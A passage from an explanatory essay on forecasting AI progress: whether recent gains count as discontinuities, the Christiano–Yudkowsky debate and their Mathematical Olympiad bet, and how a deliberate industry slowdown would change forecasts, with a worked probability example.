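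Anthropic's acceleration isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which counts only jumps of at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Two years of progress in one year puts the company one year ahead. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months looks more like a jump, but the test was too new to have an earlier trend for comparison. AI Impacts found the same problem in many historical cases.

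#### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would follow smooth trends. Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, expected fast but mostly continuous progress. He argued that with many companies competing, somebody will nearly always build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought trends were a poor guide to the most important changes. Human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but only humans built a civilisation, and someone charting the achievements of earlier apes would have had little warning of it.

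Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test, because their views allowed for similar events in the next few years. One exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at a contest from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, though he too had thought it unlikely. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, and both systems failed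 to solve it.

The result is stronger evidence that AI progress is fast than that it comes in sudden jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had scored one point below the gold-medal threshold in 2024, and several systems had perfect scores in 2026. From year to year, AI improved very quickly at the Olympiad but still passed through the intermediate levels, much as Christiano's general view implied, although he wrongly expected them to take longer.

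Christiano and Yudkowsky's main disagreement remains open because it concerns what happens once AI does most AI research. The capability indexes have risen fairly smoothly so far, which favours Christiano. But Yudkowsky argued that a smooth trend would not continue through that change, so the data from before it can't refute him.

### What if people choose to slow down?

The data behind AI trends come from years in which the leading companies were trying to move as fast as they could. Governments restricted some chip exports, but nobody deliberately slowed the whole frontier. Curves fitted to those years therefore can't estimate the effect of a decision to stop or slow down.

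A decision to slow down is now a realistic possibility. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building its successors. Anthropic has also proposed a system for companies and governments to slow down together and verify that others are doing the same.

The effect of a restriction would depend on what it limited. If every leading company delayed its next training run by three months, later models would arrive up to three months late, or less if research continued in the meantime. A limit on computation for experiments would instead lower the growth rate. In Tadepalli's model, four times as much labour makes methods improve four times as fast if computation also quadruples, but only 2.1 times as fast if computation is held fixed. He therefore sees his analysis as a reason to regulate computation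 for research, not only the size of training runs.

A company that slows down alone has less effect on the frontier, because its competitors can continue. Its slowdown would delay the date when the best available AI reaches a given level by no more than the company's lead over the next one.

Most forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's November dates, for example, assume no substantial slowdown. A forecaster can account for one in a separate step. Suppose the trend gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some threshold within one year and a 50% chance within two, and the forecaster estimates a 40% chance of an immediate slowdown that delays everything by a year. The overall chance within two years is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%.

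The two parts of that calculation are connected because governments and companies are more likely to interrupt the trend if AI is improving alarmingly fast.
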